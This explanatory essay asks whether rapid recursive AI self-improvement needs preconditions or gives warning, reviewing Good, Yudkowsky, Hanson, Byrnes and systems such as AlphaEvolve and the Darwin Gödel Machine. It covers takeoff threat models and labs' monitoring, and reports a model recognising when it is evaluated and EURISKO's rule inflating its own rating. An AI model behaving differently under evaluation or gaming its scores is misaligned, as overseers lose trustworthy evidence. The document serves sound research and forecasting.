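# Does rapid recursive self-improvement need preconditions or give warning, and what should people do if it does not?

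## What recursive self-improvement, fast takeoff and precursors are

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems help to build better AI systems, which are in turn better at that work. Humans may still take part. If each generation of systems speeds up the making of the next, progress could in principle accelerate until human researchers can no longer keep up. A fast takeoff is the extreme case, in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it within days to months. Some people hold that one could begin at any moment, without warning. Others reply that certain things have to happen first, and that people would see them happen. These are two separate claims, and much of the disagreement comes from treating them as one.

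### Good's argument and the seed AI

The classic argument comes from I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. He described the idea in 1959, according to the timeline in Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, and gave it its famous form in a paper that some bibliographies date to 1965 and others to 1966. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned in three steps:

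1. Suppose that someone builds a machine far better than the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Good's word for it was "ultraintelligent".
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine can design machines better still.
3. Those machines are better designers again, and the process repeats. Good named the result an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind.

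He also thought it more likely than not that such a machine would exist before the end of the twentieth century, a forecast quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*.

The third step needs a premise that the first two don't supply. A machine that can design a better one may improve on itself only slightly, and if each gain is smaller than the last, progress eventually stalls. The philosopher David Chalmers called the missing premise the "proportionality thesis". *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) summarises it as the claim that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design the next generation. Hall makes a related argument that even if people might build an AI that is their equal, and that AI could build another at the same level, it wouldn't follow that either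 could keep improving without limit.

Good assumes an ultraintelligent machine already exists and works out what would follow. This is a very demanding requirement, and his argument doesn't show whether a much weaker machine could start the process.

A "seed AI" is a relatively weak machine that could become much more intelligent by repeatedly redesigning itself. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *Re: AI* (Yudkowsky, 1999), a message to a mailing list, describes an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and its overall design. Each redesign makes it more intelligent and so better able to redesign itself again, until it reaches the limits of the available hardware or becomes intelligent enough to invent nanotechnology. According to the seed AI entry on LessWrong, a forum where much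 of this discussion has taken place, the program would probably begin with minimal intelligence. If that is possible, the machine that starts a takeoff could look unimpressive the day before.

In *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, Soares and Bensinger explain, from MIRI's perspective, why people expected AI to arrive through recursive self-improvement. In 2003 no approach to AI worked very well. It was reasonable to guess that researchers would have to understand intelligence before they made progress, and that they could then write a small, clean program and leave the hard work of improvement to it. Soares and Bensinger add that the self-improvement argument was mainly used to show that AI could far exceed humans, whatever the route. A commenter disputes this last claim, saying that MIRI, under its earlier name, had planned to build a seed AI.

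### The loop in today's laboratories

Deep learning worked instead. Developers train a very large network of adjustable numbers, called weights, on enormous amounts of data. The resulting system is capable but opaque, unlike a small, clean program. So today's self-improvement loop mostly takes place within a company. Its current models write code and run experiments for the next model, while people choose the goals and pay for the compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models and do experiments.

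Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes this as a progression in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). Until 2023 people wrote all the code themselves. Then chatbots supplied snippets, coding agents began to edit whole files, and agents now run code and hand hours of work to other agents. The last stage, "closing the loop", in which agents build and train models themselves, has no date. By May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, but a large gap remained in its ability to judge which goals were worth pursuing. Anthropic reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI that designs and develops its successor with full autonomy, and says that by that standard "we are not there yet".

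Under the broader definition, recursive self-improvement has already begun. Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare* reports an estimate from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, that the abilities of Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, and that AI may account for about 80% of the speed-up. METR stresses that the 80% is uncertain. The broad definition is more useful for a question about warning, because any warning would have to come while people were still taking part in the improvement or soon after they stopped.

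A broad definition of recursive self-improvement risks including systems that get better without getting better at improving themselves. Yampolskiy counts only systems that do both. His example of one that doesn't qualify is a program that rewrites other programs to run faster. Applied to its own code, it might gain 20% the first time, 3% the second, and nothing after a few more rounds. Buying more memory doesn't count either, because it makes the system faster but no more skilled at improvement.

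Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found that nearly all of them study what they call bounded self-refinement, where a system improves against a fixed outside standard, such as a set of tests, and eventually levels off. In open-ended self-improvement, the system would also change the standard or the method it uses to improve. Wen (2026), in a separate survey with the same main title, found that systems can in limited settings improve how they produce their next updates, but that existing studies don't establish that improvement reliably accelerates.

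An experiment from November 2026 comes closer to the old idea of seed AI. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), researchers at six American universities gave a model with 27 billion weights access to those weights, a workspace for editing them and some graded mathematics problems. In the second version of the set-up, eight reported sessions produced three edits that the model chose to submit. The best raised its accuracy on unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. But the improvement was not recursive, because every session started from the original weights and no improved version was given the chance to improve itself further. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or broke themselves.

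### Fast takeoff and AGI

"Fast" here describes how long the whole rise in AI capability takes, whether progress jumps or follows a smooth curve that gets very steep. The difference matters for warning, because people might notice the early part of a smooth curve. The timescale of months has some basis in existing work. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* refers to economic models in which automated AI research compresses many years of progress, at the current rate, into months.

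Takeoff and recursive self-improvement often appear together, but each can happen alone. Soares and Bensinger think that people doing ordinary research might stumble on an AI that does extraordinary things before it does much work on itself. According to AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, Yudkowsky now holds a similar view, that ordinary improvements by humans may produce big leaps before any self-improvement. An AI might also become more capable quickly by seizing a lot of extra hardware, yet fail Yampolskiy's test for recursive self-improvement.

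Recursive self-improvement can also happen without a fast takeoff. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) sketched three outcomes. In a "fizzle", reinvested effort yields so little that progress levels off. In a "combustion", AI raises the growth rate of the whole economy gradually enough to give people some chance to react. A single system quickly pulls ahead only in an "explosion". AISafety.info notes that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers an intelligence explosion very likely but still predicts a slow takeoff.

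Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks. People disagree about how capable a system must be to qualify, and about whether existing systems already do. The LessWrong entry classes a seed AI as an AGI even while its intelligence is minimal. On that usage, "AGI must come first" is true of any seed AI by definition, so it offers no reassurance. The claim is informative only if AGI requires something that a weak self-improving program would lack.

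### Dry fuel, smoke and the fire bell

A precondition is something that must be true before a fast takeoff can begin, whether or not anyone can see it. A precursor is an observable event or measurement that comes before a fast takeoff and makes it more likely that one is near. An alarm is a precursor that most relevant people agree in advance to treat as a reason to act. In a barn fire, dry hay is a precondition, smoke is a precursor, and the fire bell is an alarm. Without an agreed alarm, people can still dispute whether a precursor means that a takeoff is near.

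AI has some partial alarms. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for dangerous abilities. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's commentary on the company's November 2026 safety report, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model it has deployed externally that meets the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that before widening its own use of the model, OpenAI tested the model's behaviour, improved the isolation of its research environments and built a central system that watches the model's tasks and can stop them. The threshold led OpenAI to act, but it did not oblige rivals to do anything. Thezvi also doubted that OpenAI's steps would be enough when it mattered most.

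Whether a takeoff has preconditions is independent of whether it gives warning signs, so there are four possible combinations. "No preconditions" is best read as "no preconditions still unmet", because even the most abrupt takeoff needs computers.

| | Visible signs beforehand | No visible signs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Something is still missing** | AI has to master research judgment first, and tests show it getting closer year by year. | AI has to master some skill that nobody tests, and acquires it during an ordinary training run. |
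| **Nothing is still missing** | Existing models and compute are enough, but the first rounds are slow and clumsy, and leave weeks of odd results. | Existing models and compute are enough, someone hits on the right method, and the climb is over before anyone understands the results. |

The bottom right-hand cell is the "any time, without warning" position. Showing that AGI or anything else is still missing moves us up a row, but not to the left. If a fast takeoff requires AGI, then AGI must come first, but it might go unrecognised, and the takeoff might follow within a couple of days. Useful warning requires someone able to tell that the precondition has been met. It also requires lead time, the time between a recognised precursor and the point at which action is too late. A takeoff might still give many warning signs even if every precondition is already in place.

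The first nuclear reactor is a physical example of a threshold that can be hard to see. Yudkowsky uses it to introduce the mathematics of feedback, and explicitly cautions that he isn't arguing by analogy. In a pile of uranium and graphite, the multiplication factor *k* is the average number of neutrons that result from the fissions one neutron causes. The reaction dies down if *k* is below 1 and grows exponentially if it is above 1. In Chicago in December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team drew out a neutron-absorbing rod a little at a time. At each step the neutron level rose and then flattened. Before the team pulled the rod out another twelve inches, Fermi announced that this time the level would keep climbing. It did, doubling every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down.

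At that point *k* was 1.0006. The growth was slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerge late. If they had all emerged immediately, with *k* the same, the neutron level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Someone watching only the chart would have seen another rise that began much like the earlier ones. Fermi knew from theory where the threshold lay, but nobody has a comparable theory of when an AI's work on AI becomes self-sustaining.

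AI tests can also miss a threshold in other ways. Infobae reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being evaluated, which makes its test results a less reliable guide to how it behaves elsewhere. Evaluators can also watch for the wrong thing. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company's argument overlooked the possibility that AI research could speed up substantially before it is fully automated. A lab that treats full automation as the threshold might therefore be waiting for something a takeoff doesn't require.

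Outsiders have even less to go on, because, as Chen and colleagues point out, they can see the most advanced work only through what the laboratories choose to publish. Perrigo (2026), in the TIME article *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race*, describes the companies' efforts to build self-improving AI as "secretive". Even Anthropic, which has inside access, concedes that it may be impossible to build tools that would show which trendline AI development is on. That leaves two questions, which need different evidence. The first is whether the loop already running in these laboratories could start to run away now, with nothing further required. The second is whether anyone would notice in time if it did.

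## The argument that a fast takeoff could begin at any time

Most of the case for a takeoff that could start without warning comes from Yudkowsky's writing between 2008 and 2013. Put in order, it goes like this:

1. Improving AI takes skill at designing AI. It doesn't take skill at everything people do.
2. When an AI improves itself, it also gets better at finding the next improvement, so a small edge can turn into a very large one.
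3. The world already has enough computer hardware for this to happen.
4. All that's missing is an insight into what program to run. Someone could have it on any given day, and we know of no sign that would come first.
5. So a fast takeoff could begin at any time, without warning.

Line 5 goes further than Yudkowsky does, and the steps leading to it aren't equally strong.

### Skill at designing AI

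Yudkowsky thinks recursive self-improvement requires much less than Good's ultraintelligent machine. An AI might, for instance, be very good at computer science but still bad at charming and manipulating people.

He also thinks the designer might not have to be as intelligent as a human computer scientist. Natural selection has no foresight and no understanding of algorithms, but it produced human intelligence over the course of perhaps 10^30 to 10^40 organisms. Human engineers try far fewer designs but choose them far better. An AI could fall in between, searching more cleverly than evolution and trying many more designs than people can. Each improvement could also help the AI find the next one, whereas the intelligence of *Homo erectus* was never used to plan later mutations.

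Yudkowsky's upper limit for the ability needed to start a takeoff is an AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, but faster and working on many lines of research at once. If that AI couldn't design something better than itself, people couldn't either. His median guess lies between this and an improved optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. That range is huge, and he admits that he bases it mostly on ignorance. An AI that is weak at design might make no progress, just as mice would struggle to do better than chance at modifying mice. People would then have to keep making the improvements until an AI could do computer science about as well as they can. So it's plausible that skill at AI design is enough to start a takeoff, but we don't know how much skill is needed, or whether a machine could have that much without being good at most other things too.

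### The feedback loop and the nuclear pile

Yudkowsky defended the feedback step against the economist Robin Hanson in a series of blog posts in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange ("foom" is slang for a very fast takeoff). Yudkowsky's post "Hard Takeoff" compares self-improvement to reinvesting the returns on a bond in more bonds. He expects a system that works on itself either to run out of improvements quickly or to improve too fast for people to follow. Slower, sustained progress would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, which he thinks is unlikely.

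I think this argument skips a step. Growth can compound at 2% or at 200%, so we can't infer from feedback alone whether a doubling takes an hour or a decade. We also need the numbers that go into a growth equation. Yudkowsky's conclusion depends on treating the speed as a random draw from an enormous range, of which human timescales are a very small part. But people do nearly all of the work at the start, on chips that people make, so the process begins at a human pace. Something then has to make it much faster.

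Yudkowsky uses the nuclear pile to illustrate how narrow the line between fizzling out and running away can be. In the 2008 debate he contrasted a multiplication factor *k* of 0.9994 with one of 1.0006, a difference of about 0.12 per cent. When *k* is below 1, each neutron starts a chain that averages 1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1/(1 − *k*) neutrons in total, including the first. That is 100 neutrons when *k* is 0.99, 1,000 when it is 0.999, and about 1,670 when it is 0.9994. When *k* is 1.0006, the sum grows without limit.

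The figures for Fermi's pile are consistent. With *k* at 1.0006, the number of neutrons takes about 1,155 generations to double. The two-minute doubling time therefore implies an average generation of about a tenth of a second, which is reasonable given the delayed neutrons. In twenty-eight minutes, the number of neutrons doubles fourteen times, growing roughly 16,000-fold.

But the same arithmetic shows that crossing the threshold doesn't by itself determine how fast the process grows. The speed depends on both *k* and the generation time, which for AI is the time one full round of the improvement loop takes. Suppose that a round took three months and that each round's improvements led to 1.0006 times as many in the next. The process would be self-sustaining, but the number of improvements per round would take almost 290 years to double. A fast takeoff requires a *k* well above 1, very short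 rounds, or both.

The pile is also a poor example of a threshold that nobody could see coming. By the formula above, the plateaus that Fermi's team saw get higher as *k* approaches 1, so someone who knows the formula can estimate where the threshold lies before reaching it. Fermi had calculated that the pile would become critical between its 56th and 57th layers. Adding uranium in big steps without such a calculation would have been dangerous, and nobody can yet make one for AI. Yudkowsky also warns that AI won't have one tidy *k*, because each improvement has to be new; nobody can apply the same one to the same line of code twice.

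### Surplus hardware

A slow self-improver might speed up suddenly if it gained much more hardware. In "Hard Takeoff", Yudkowsky imagines an AI running on a thousand processors and improving so slowly that its planned changes would take another fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet or rents a bigger cluster. He allows that 10,000 times as much computing power might make it only ten times as fast at improving itself.

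On those numbers, fifty years become five. This is a big change, but a fast takeoff would also require feedback. Every later improvement would run on the larger base of hardware and might lead to more improvements. Yudkowsky compares this with human evolution, in which brains grew about fivefold over roughly five million years. He says a program might spread onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes.

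He suspects a second kind of surplus in the speed of individual chips. Neurons fire about a hundred times a second, while processors in 2008 already ran at about two billion cycles a second. If people lack only the knowledge of how to use that speed for thinking, discovering it could produce a sudden jump.

Critics doubt that there is so much to gain. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* argues that the brain already uses its hardware efficiently, which leaves little room for an AI to improve on it. In the discussion of *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom 2*, one participant expects software alone to bring a gain of between 10 and 1,000 times before progress has to wait for slow and expensive changes to hardware. This participant worries about a gain of around 100 times over six to twelve months, whereas some stories describe 10,000 times or more within days. Another reader objected to the argument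 from the brain's efficiency because a similar argument would seem to show that humans couldn't have pulled so far ahead of other animals.

Better evidence supports the modest claim that one training run using about as much computation as a human lifetime is now affordable. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1*, a 2025 essay, put that amount at very roughly 3 × 10^23 arithmetic operations. Buying that much cost about $200,000 at the time, and the commenter expected the price to fall to around $30,000 within five years. But the more confident we are that hardware has been sufficient for some time, the more the absence of a takeoff suggests that the missing insight is hard to find.

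### Hanson's reply

Hanson doubted that one insight would be enough. He opened the debate by describing an imaginary company called UberTool, which makes tools for improving tools. It keeps its best improvements to itself and uses them to make more, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that such a company had even a tiny chance of success.

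The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build a set of rapidly improving tools. Engelbart's team did much of what he had planned, and in 1968 it demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. But the team didn't become radically more productive, even at improving its own tools, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson didn't think a few more key insights would have made much difference, because most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually build up in a large community of people who make and use the tools.

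He added that people copy each other's inventions, which limits how far the first inventor can get ahead. By contrast, early humans left chimpanzees behind because a useful gene in one species couldn't spread to the other. By his count, no more than three bursts of mutual improvement have substantially changed the world's economic growth rate.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart had improved people's tools but not their brains, while a self-improving AI would change the system that does the thinking. He added that people couldn't copy such an advance, because they can't install a better cortex. Hanson objected that other AIs could copy it, and asked why one AI's discoveries wouldn't soon spread to the rest.

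Yudkowsky later argued that a single AI is more likely to pull ahead if a few secretive projects use designs too different for them to exchange improvements easily. Many similar AIs would probably advance together if each could gain more by selling an innovation than by keeping it. He conceded that open-source chess programs had progressed faster because their makers shared ideas, and said this had made him take Hanson's view more seriously. He still expected one AI to win, mainly because he expected the returns to self-improvement to be very large. In his deliberately extreme example, an AI finds a simple trick that makes it superintelligent five seconds later, and its nearest rival is unlikely to find the trick in that time.

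I think Hanson's history weakens the claim that only one insight is missing. Thousands of small improvements, made by many people, would be much harder to overlook. But his examples don't show that the change would be slow. He predicted that machine intelligence would eventually make the world economy double in a month to a year, which would be hard for anyone to keep up with, however many companies took part.

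### A sudden new paradigm

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025) argues for a sudden takeoff without relying on recursive self-improvement. He doesn't expect large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, ever to reach superintelligence, by which he means AI that figures things out much better and faster than humans in essentially every field. He thinks someone will eventually discover a different kind of learning algorithm, closer to the brain's.

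He cites the human cortex as evidence that there is something to discover. He describes it as more or less a single learning algorithm, spread over about 100 million similar units. Nobody knows how it works, but the instructions for building a brain have to fit in a fairly small genome, and the same basic design was enough for people to invent farming, science and rockets.

Byrnes guesses that going from the first results that look at all like AGI to superintelligence might take up to 30 person-years of research, and possibly almost none. By his account, the forecast *AI 2027* puts this at millions of person-years. He expects the transition to take at most two years of calendar time, and wouldn't rule out a single training run passing both points in the same week. He thinks one gaming graphics card might be enough to train a human-level system from scratch, perhaps in a couple of weeks.

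The takeoff would be sudden because of how such a system would learn. Language models gain a lot of ability early on by imitating human text, but a brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did. Byrnes expects most of the research to go into reaching the point where it can do anything useful that language models can't. Until then it would look like a toy. After that, he thinks, little would stop it from passing human level. He can't think of an obstacle that would let the system do impressive things but keep it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments, and he challenges people who expect a slower rise to name one.

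This is weak evidence that there isn't one, especially when nobody knows what the algorithm is. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely advance through sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier. His exceptions include wheeled suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. One reader complained that he supports his most controversial claims only with intuition. Another pointed out that the success of language models is the main reason people expect AGI soon. If those models stall, as Byrnes predicts, it is unclear why their replacement should arrive in the next five or ten years.

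The commenter who estimated the cost of a lifetime of computation gave the best answer to this, which is that researchers can now afford many experiments at the scale of a human brain. But the commenter thought cheap computation and growing investment alone shouldn't raise the chance above about 25% within ten years.

In Byrnes's scenario, takeoff still requires AGI, but AGI arrives suddenly, and superintelligence follows so closely that people have little or no time to react. He thinks someone still has to discover the algorithm. His version adds the possibility that an enormous precondition is unmet today and that almost nobody will notice when it is met.

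### What "at any time" can mean

There may be a sign that would come before a takeoff even if nobody knows of one. A visitor to Fermi's laboratory who didn't know about neutrons would not have recognized the rising plateaus on the chart as a warning.

Even if a takeoff would come without warning, it would not necessarily be likely soon. An atom of uranium-238 decays without any known warning and could do so in the next second, but this is very unlikely because its half-life is about four and a half billion years.

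The phrase "at any time" causes much of the confusion because it can mean at least three things. The first is that a takeoff has no preconditions, which hardly anyone seems to believe when they spell out their view. Byrnes thinks a takeoff requires a new paradigm. In "Hard Takeoff", Yudkowsky expected runaway improvement to begin when an AI could do AI theory the way human researchers do, although a slower cascade might start earlier.

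The claim that a fast takeoff could begin at any time could also mean that the preconditions are already in place and nobody has noticed. I don't see how to rule this out, but each year without a takeoff is evidence against it. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance that everything is in place and, if it is, a 10% chance each year that somebody sets off a takeoff. The chance of a takeoff in the first year is then 2%. If ten years pass without one and nothing else changes, the 20% should fall to about 8%, and the yearly chance to 0.8%. But other things do change, and every new model or method might supply whatever was missing, so a decade without a takeoff is weaker evidence about next year's systems than about the ones we've already tried.

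The weakest meaning is that the hazard rate is never zero. The hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in the next period, given that it hasn't happened yet. In this sense a house fire can also start at any time, and nobody concludes that there will be one tonight. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the hazard rate for a fast takeoff is a constant 2% a year:

| Period | Chance of a takeoff |
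| --- | --- |
| Tomorrow | about 1 in 18,000 |
| The next month | about 1 in 600 |
| The next ten years | about 18% |
| The next thirty years | about 45% |

The ten-year figure is one minus the chance of going ten years in a row without a takeoff, or 1 − 0.98^10. It's high enough to take very seriously, but the chance for tomorrow is tiny. Someone who thought there was a 1% chance of a takeoff tomorrow, and the same chance each day after that, would have to be about 97% sure of one within a year. People who speak as if it might well happen tonight probably don't believe that. The commenter's ceiling of 25% in ten years works out at about 2.8% a year if spread evenly, though it was for AGI arriving and not for a fast takeoff.

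Yudkowsky draws a similar distinction. AI researchers keep producing programs that search more designs, or search them more intelligently, than any before. He can't rule out that one of these will set off a takeoff, but so far none has. For cases like this he suggests Laplace's rule of succession, a way of estimating a probability when you know almost nothing except the record of past attempts. After *n* failures in a row, the rule gives the next attempt a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of success.

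Suppose there has been one such advance a year for sixty years. Under the rule, the next one has a 1 in 62 chance of succeeding, and there is about a 33% chance that at least one of the next thirty succeeds. If we count ten advances a year instead, the chance for the next one drops to 1 in 602, but the chance over thirty years stays at about 33%. What we count as an advance therefore greatly affects the chance for the next one but hardly changes the chance over decades. I wouldn't put much weight on the 33%, since the rule doesn't use anything we know about how AI works. But it shows how someone can be quite worried about the coming decades without being very worried about next week.

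Christiano, who expects a more gradual takeoff, has pointed out that expecting a sudden one can be a reason to expect it either sooner or later. If AI can have little effect on the world until the decisive step, then the lack of a large effect so far doesn't show that the step is far off, and it might come soon. But if early AI has little effect, it also earns little money, attracts little investment and does little to speed up research, so the step might take longer to reach. Byrnes, who expects one of the most abrupt takeoffs anyone has described, guessed in 2025 that AGI would arrive in "probably 5–25 years".

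## Whether artificial general intelligence has to come first

Byrnes's takeoff starts with AGI, and so did Good's. Many people draw a comforting conclusion: AGI doesn't exist yet, so a fast takeoff can't begin tonight. For this to hold, every route to a fast takeoff has to pass through AGI, including routes in which an AI is good at building AI and at little else. The argument that they all do goes like this:

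1. Making better AI takes several kinds of work. Someone has to think of ideas, write code, run experiments, judge the results and find data to train on.
2. When AI speeds up one kind of work, the others hold progress back, so the bottleneck moves.
3. Nobody can list the bottlenecks in advance. To keep improving, a system must be able to clear whichever one comes next, including kinds it has never met.
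4. A system that can do this is general.
5. So AGI comes before sustained self-improvement.

The second step is arithmetic. Suppose the five kinds of work take equal time and are done one after another. If AI makes four of them ten times as fast, the whole process becomes about 3.6 times as fast. If AI makes those four instantaneous, the process becomes five times as fast, and it can't get any faster unless the fifth speeds up too.

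The argument goes wrong between steps 4 and 5. The first four steps require only a system general across AI research, and most of the tasks AGI covers have nothing to do with AI research. An AI like the one Yudkowsky imagined, very good at computer science but bad at charming people, might still get past every bottleneck between one model and the next.

One defence is that these abilities tend to arrive together. One basic brain design was enough for everything on Byrnes's list, from farming to rockets, so a machine with the same basic abilities might get everything at about the same time. But the basic abilities could themselves be a collection of tools, and a different collection might cover AI research and leave big gaps elsewhere. The record of AI so far is mixed. Salib (2024) notes in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that GPT-3 was better than GPT-2 at many tasks and worse at few or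 none, and that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 in the same way. But chess engines and programs that predict protein shapes became superhuman without becoming more general.

An AI that can do all of AI research will probably be quite good at many other things too, at least if it is developed from today's language models. Broad ability is therefore likely to accompany a takeoff, but it isn't required, because a company that wanted to automate its own research could train its AI intensively for that and ignore other abilities.

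Some people count anything that can keep improving itself as AGI. Like the LessWrong usage that makes every seed AI an AGI, this is circular. It makes AGI come first by definition, which offers no reassurance. A useful version of the claim has to name an ability that someone can test for beforehand. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* suggests that the missing ability may be flexible reasoning that carries lessons from one field to another, but adds that the label matters less than whether a system can reliably redesign itself.

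"AGI must come first" could also mean any of these:

- Any feedback, in which AI helps to make better AI, requires AGI.
- Feedback that runs without people requires AGI.
- Explosive feedback, in which progress keeps accelerating, requires AGI.

Several programs that hardly anyone would call AGI have already improved themselves or the systems they depend on. They are the best available test of these claims.

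### What narrow self-improvers have done

An early example is EURISKO, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980. It was a collection of rules of thumb for discovering useful ideas, and some of the rules could rewrite other rules or themselves. In 1981, with Lenat sifting its results, EURISKO designed a fleet that won a national tournament of a space-battle game. The win doesn't show that EURISKO got better at improving itself, and over time it produced fewer good new rules. One rule earned a high rating by listing itself as the discoverer of other valuable rules. In his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky argued that EURISKO changed itself only by trial and error or by simple recipes, which weren't enough for so hard a search.

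AlphaEvolve uses Google's Gemini models to improve programs, and it has sped up the training of their successors. Google DeepMind's paper *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes how the models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator runs and scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication that is central to Gemini models. This made the operation 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

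This refutes the claim that any feedback at all requires AGI, but such feedback can be weak. The gap between 23% and 1% implies that this operation took up about a twentieth of the training time, so even making it instantaneous would have saved only about 5%. If each round of discovery cut training time by another 1%, halving it would take 69 rounds, and there would have to be something new to find in each one.

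Google also reports that a scheduling rule from AlphaEvolve recovers an average of 0.7% of its worldwide computing resources, and that AlphaEvolve made another low-level operation used in AI models up to 32.5% faster. Perhaps most important for self-improvement, Google says that work on such operations now takes days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert work. This shortens the generation time of one small part of the loop.

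AlphaEvolve can also discover mathematical results that people had missed. It found a way to multiply four-by-four matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 needs. Google DeepMind also tried it on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and beat it in 20%.

But this works only when a computer can check the answer. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that the user typically supplies the evaluator. Writing down what to aim for can be slow. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the hidden constraints and rewards that guided AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions. The bottleneck had moved from finding answers to defining a good one, as the argument that AGI must come first implies. A year after the launch, Google DeepMind's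 *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the system's algorithms were running in critical parts of Google's infrastructure, which is a wider range of uses but not a runaway loop.

AlphaEvolve left its own method of searching alone. The Darwin Gödel Machine goes further by working on the program that does the improving. Its name comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a hypothetical AI that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, used tests instead. They started with one coding agent, which consisted of a language model and the ordinary code that gave it tools and instructions. Each round had three steps:

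1. The system picked an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants.
2. That agent examined the logs of its own test results, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code.
3. The new agent attempted a set of programming tasks. If it could still edit code, it joined the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark based on real software projects, up from 20% for the original agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had built more precise editing tools and had started to make several attempts at a task and choose the best. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, so a search that discarded every such agent would have missed it.

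To test whether recursion mattered, the researchers ran a version in which the original agent wrote all the changes, so its descendants could get better at programming but the agent making the changes stayed the same. That version improved early and then tapered off, while the full system kept improving. This is decent evidence that better agents were also better at producing improved agents, as Yampolskiy's strict test requires. The evidence is still indirect, because Zhang, Hu and colleagues assume that a higher score on programming tasks means more skill at self-modification.

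The system couldn't change its language model, the benchmarks or the procedure for choosing parents. A single SWE-bench run took about two weeks, and the best agent still fell short of the leading commercial ones. Nobody knows whether a longer run would have kept improving. The new tools also helped when the researchers swapped in a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With that model, the original agent scored 19% and the improved one 59.5%. Later researchers have changed the search itself. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search with a measure of how productive a family of agents is, so an agent can be selected because its descendants do well.

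So a feedback loop can run without people or AGI if the task is narrow enough. For 80 rounds, no person had to choose or write a change, although people had chosen the goal, the test and the limits before the first round.

AutoResearch comes closer to the daily work of an AI laboratory. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, released it in early 2026. An AI agent edits the file that defines and trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the edit if the model gets better at predicting text it hasn't seen. The agent then tries another edit. Karpathy wrote the agent's instructions, and the agent doesn't change the scoring code.

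The newsletter writer adlrocha reports in *Auto-research* that the agent improved the prediction score by 2.82% in one session of ten and a half hours. One of its fixes corrected an oversight that skilled researchers had missed for months. Together, the improvements cut the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Karpathy then told the agent to look for ideas in a related project, and the time fell to 1.65 hours.

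Critics complained that Karpathy had mostly rediscovered AutoML, a family of older methods in which one program runs experiments to tune another (Fortune, 2026). That is partly fair, since many of the gains came from adjusting settings, but in the later round the agent also wrote new components for the model, and some of them helped. A more serious limit is that the loop isn't recursive, because the small model gets better but never becomes the agent that does the research.

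A larger experiment of the same kind produced a smaller gain. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents try to reduce the number of steps needed to train a model to a target score. In about 10,000 runs, using roughly 14,000 hours on H200s (high-end AI chips), the agents lowered the record from a human baseline of 2,990 steps to 2,930, or by 2%. They were very good at searching through settings and combining methods. The gain is impressive because people had already worked hard to lower the record, but it is far from an intelligence explosion.

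### Does an explosion need AGI?

None of these programs set off an intelligence explosion, but their designers let them change very little. EURISKO had no language model, AlphaEvolve needs an external score for its results, the Darwin Gödel Machine couldn't retrain its model, and AutoResearch edits only one file. Their small gains show that narrow loops often level off. Those gains can't show what would happen if one system could work on every part at once, or if a laboratory combined many narrow systems.

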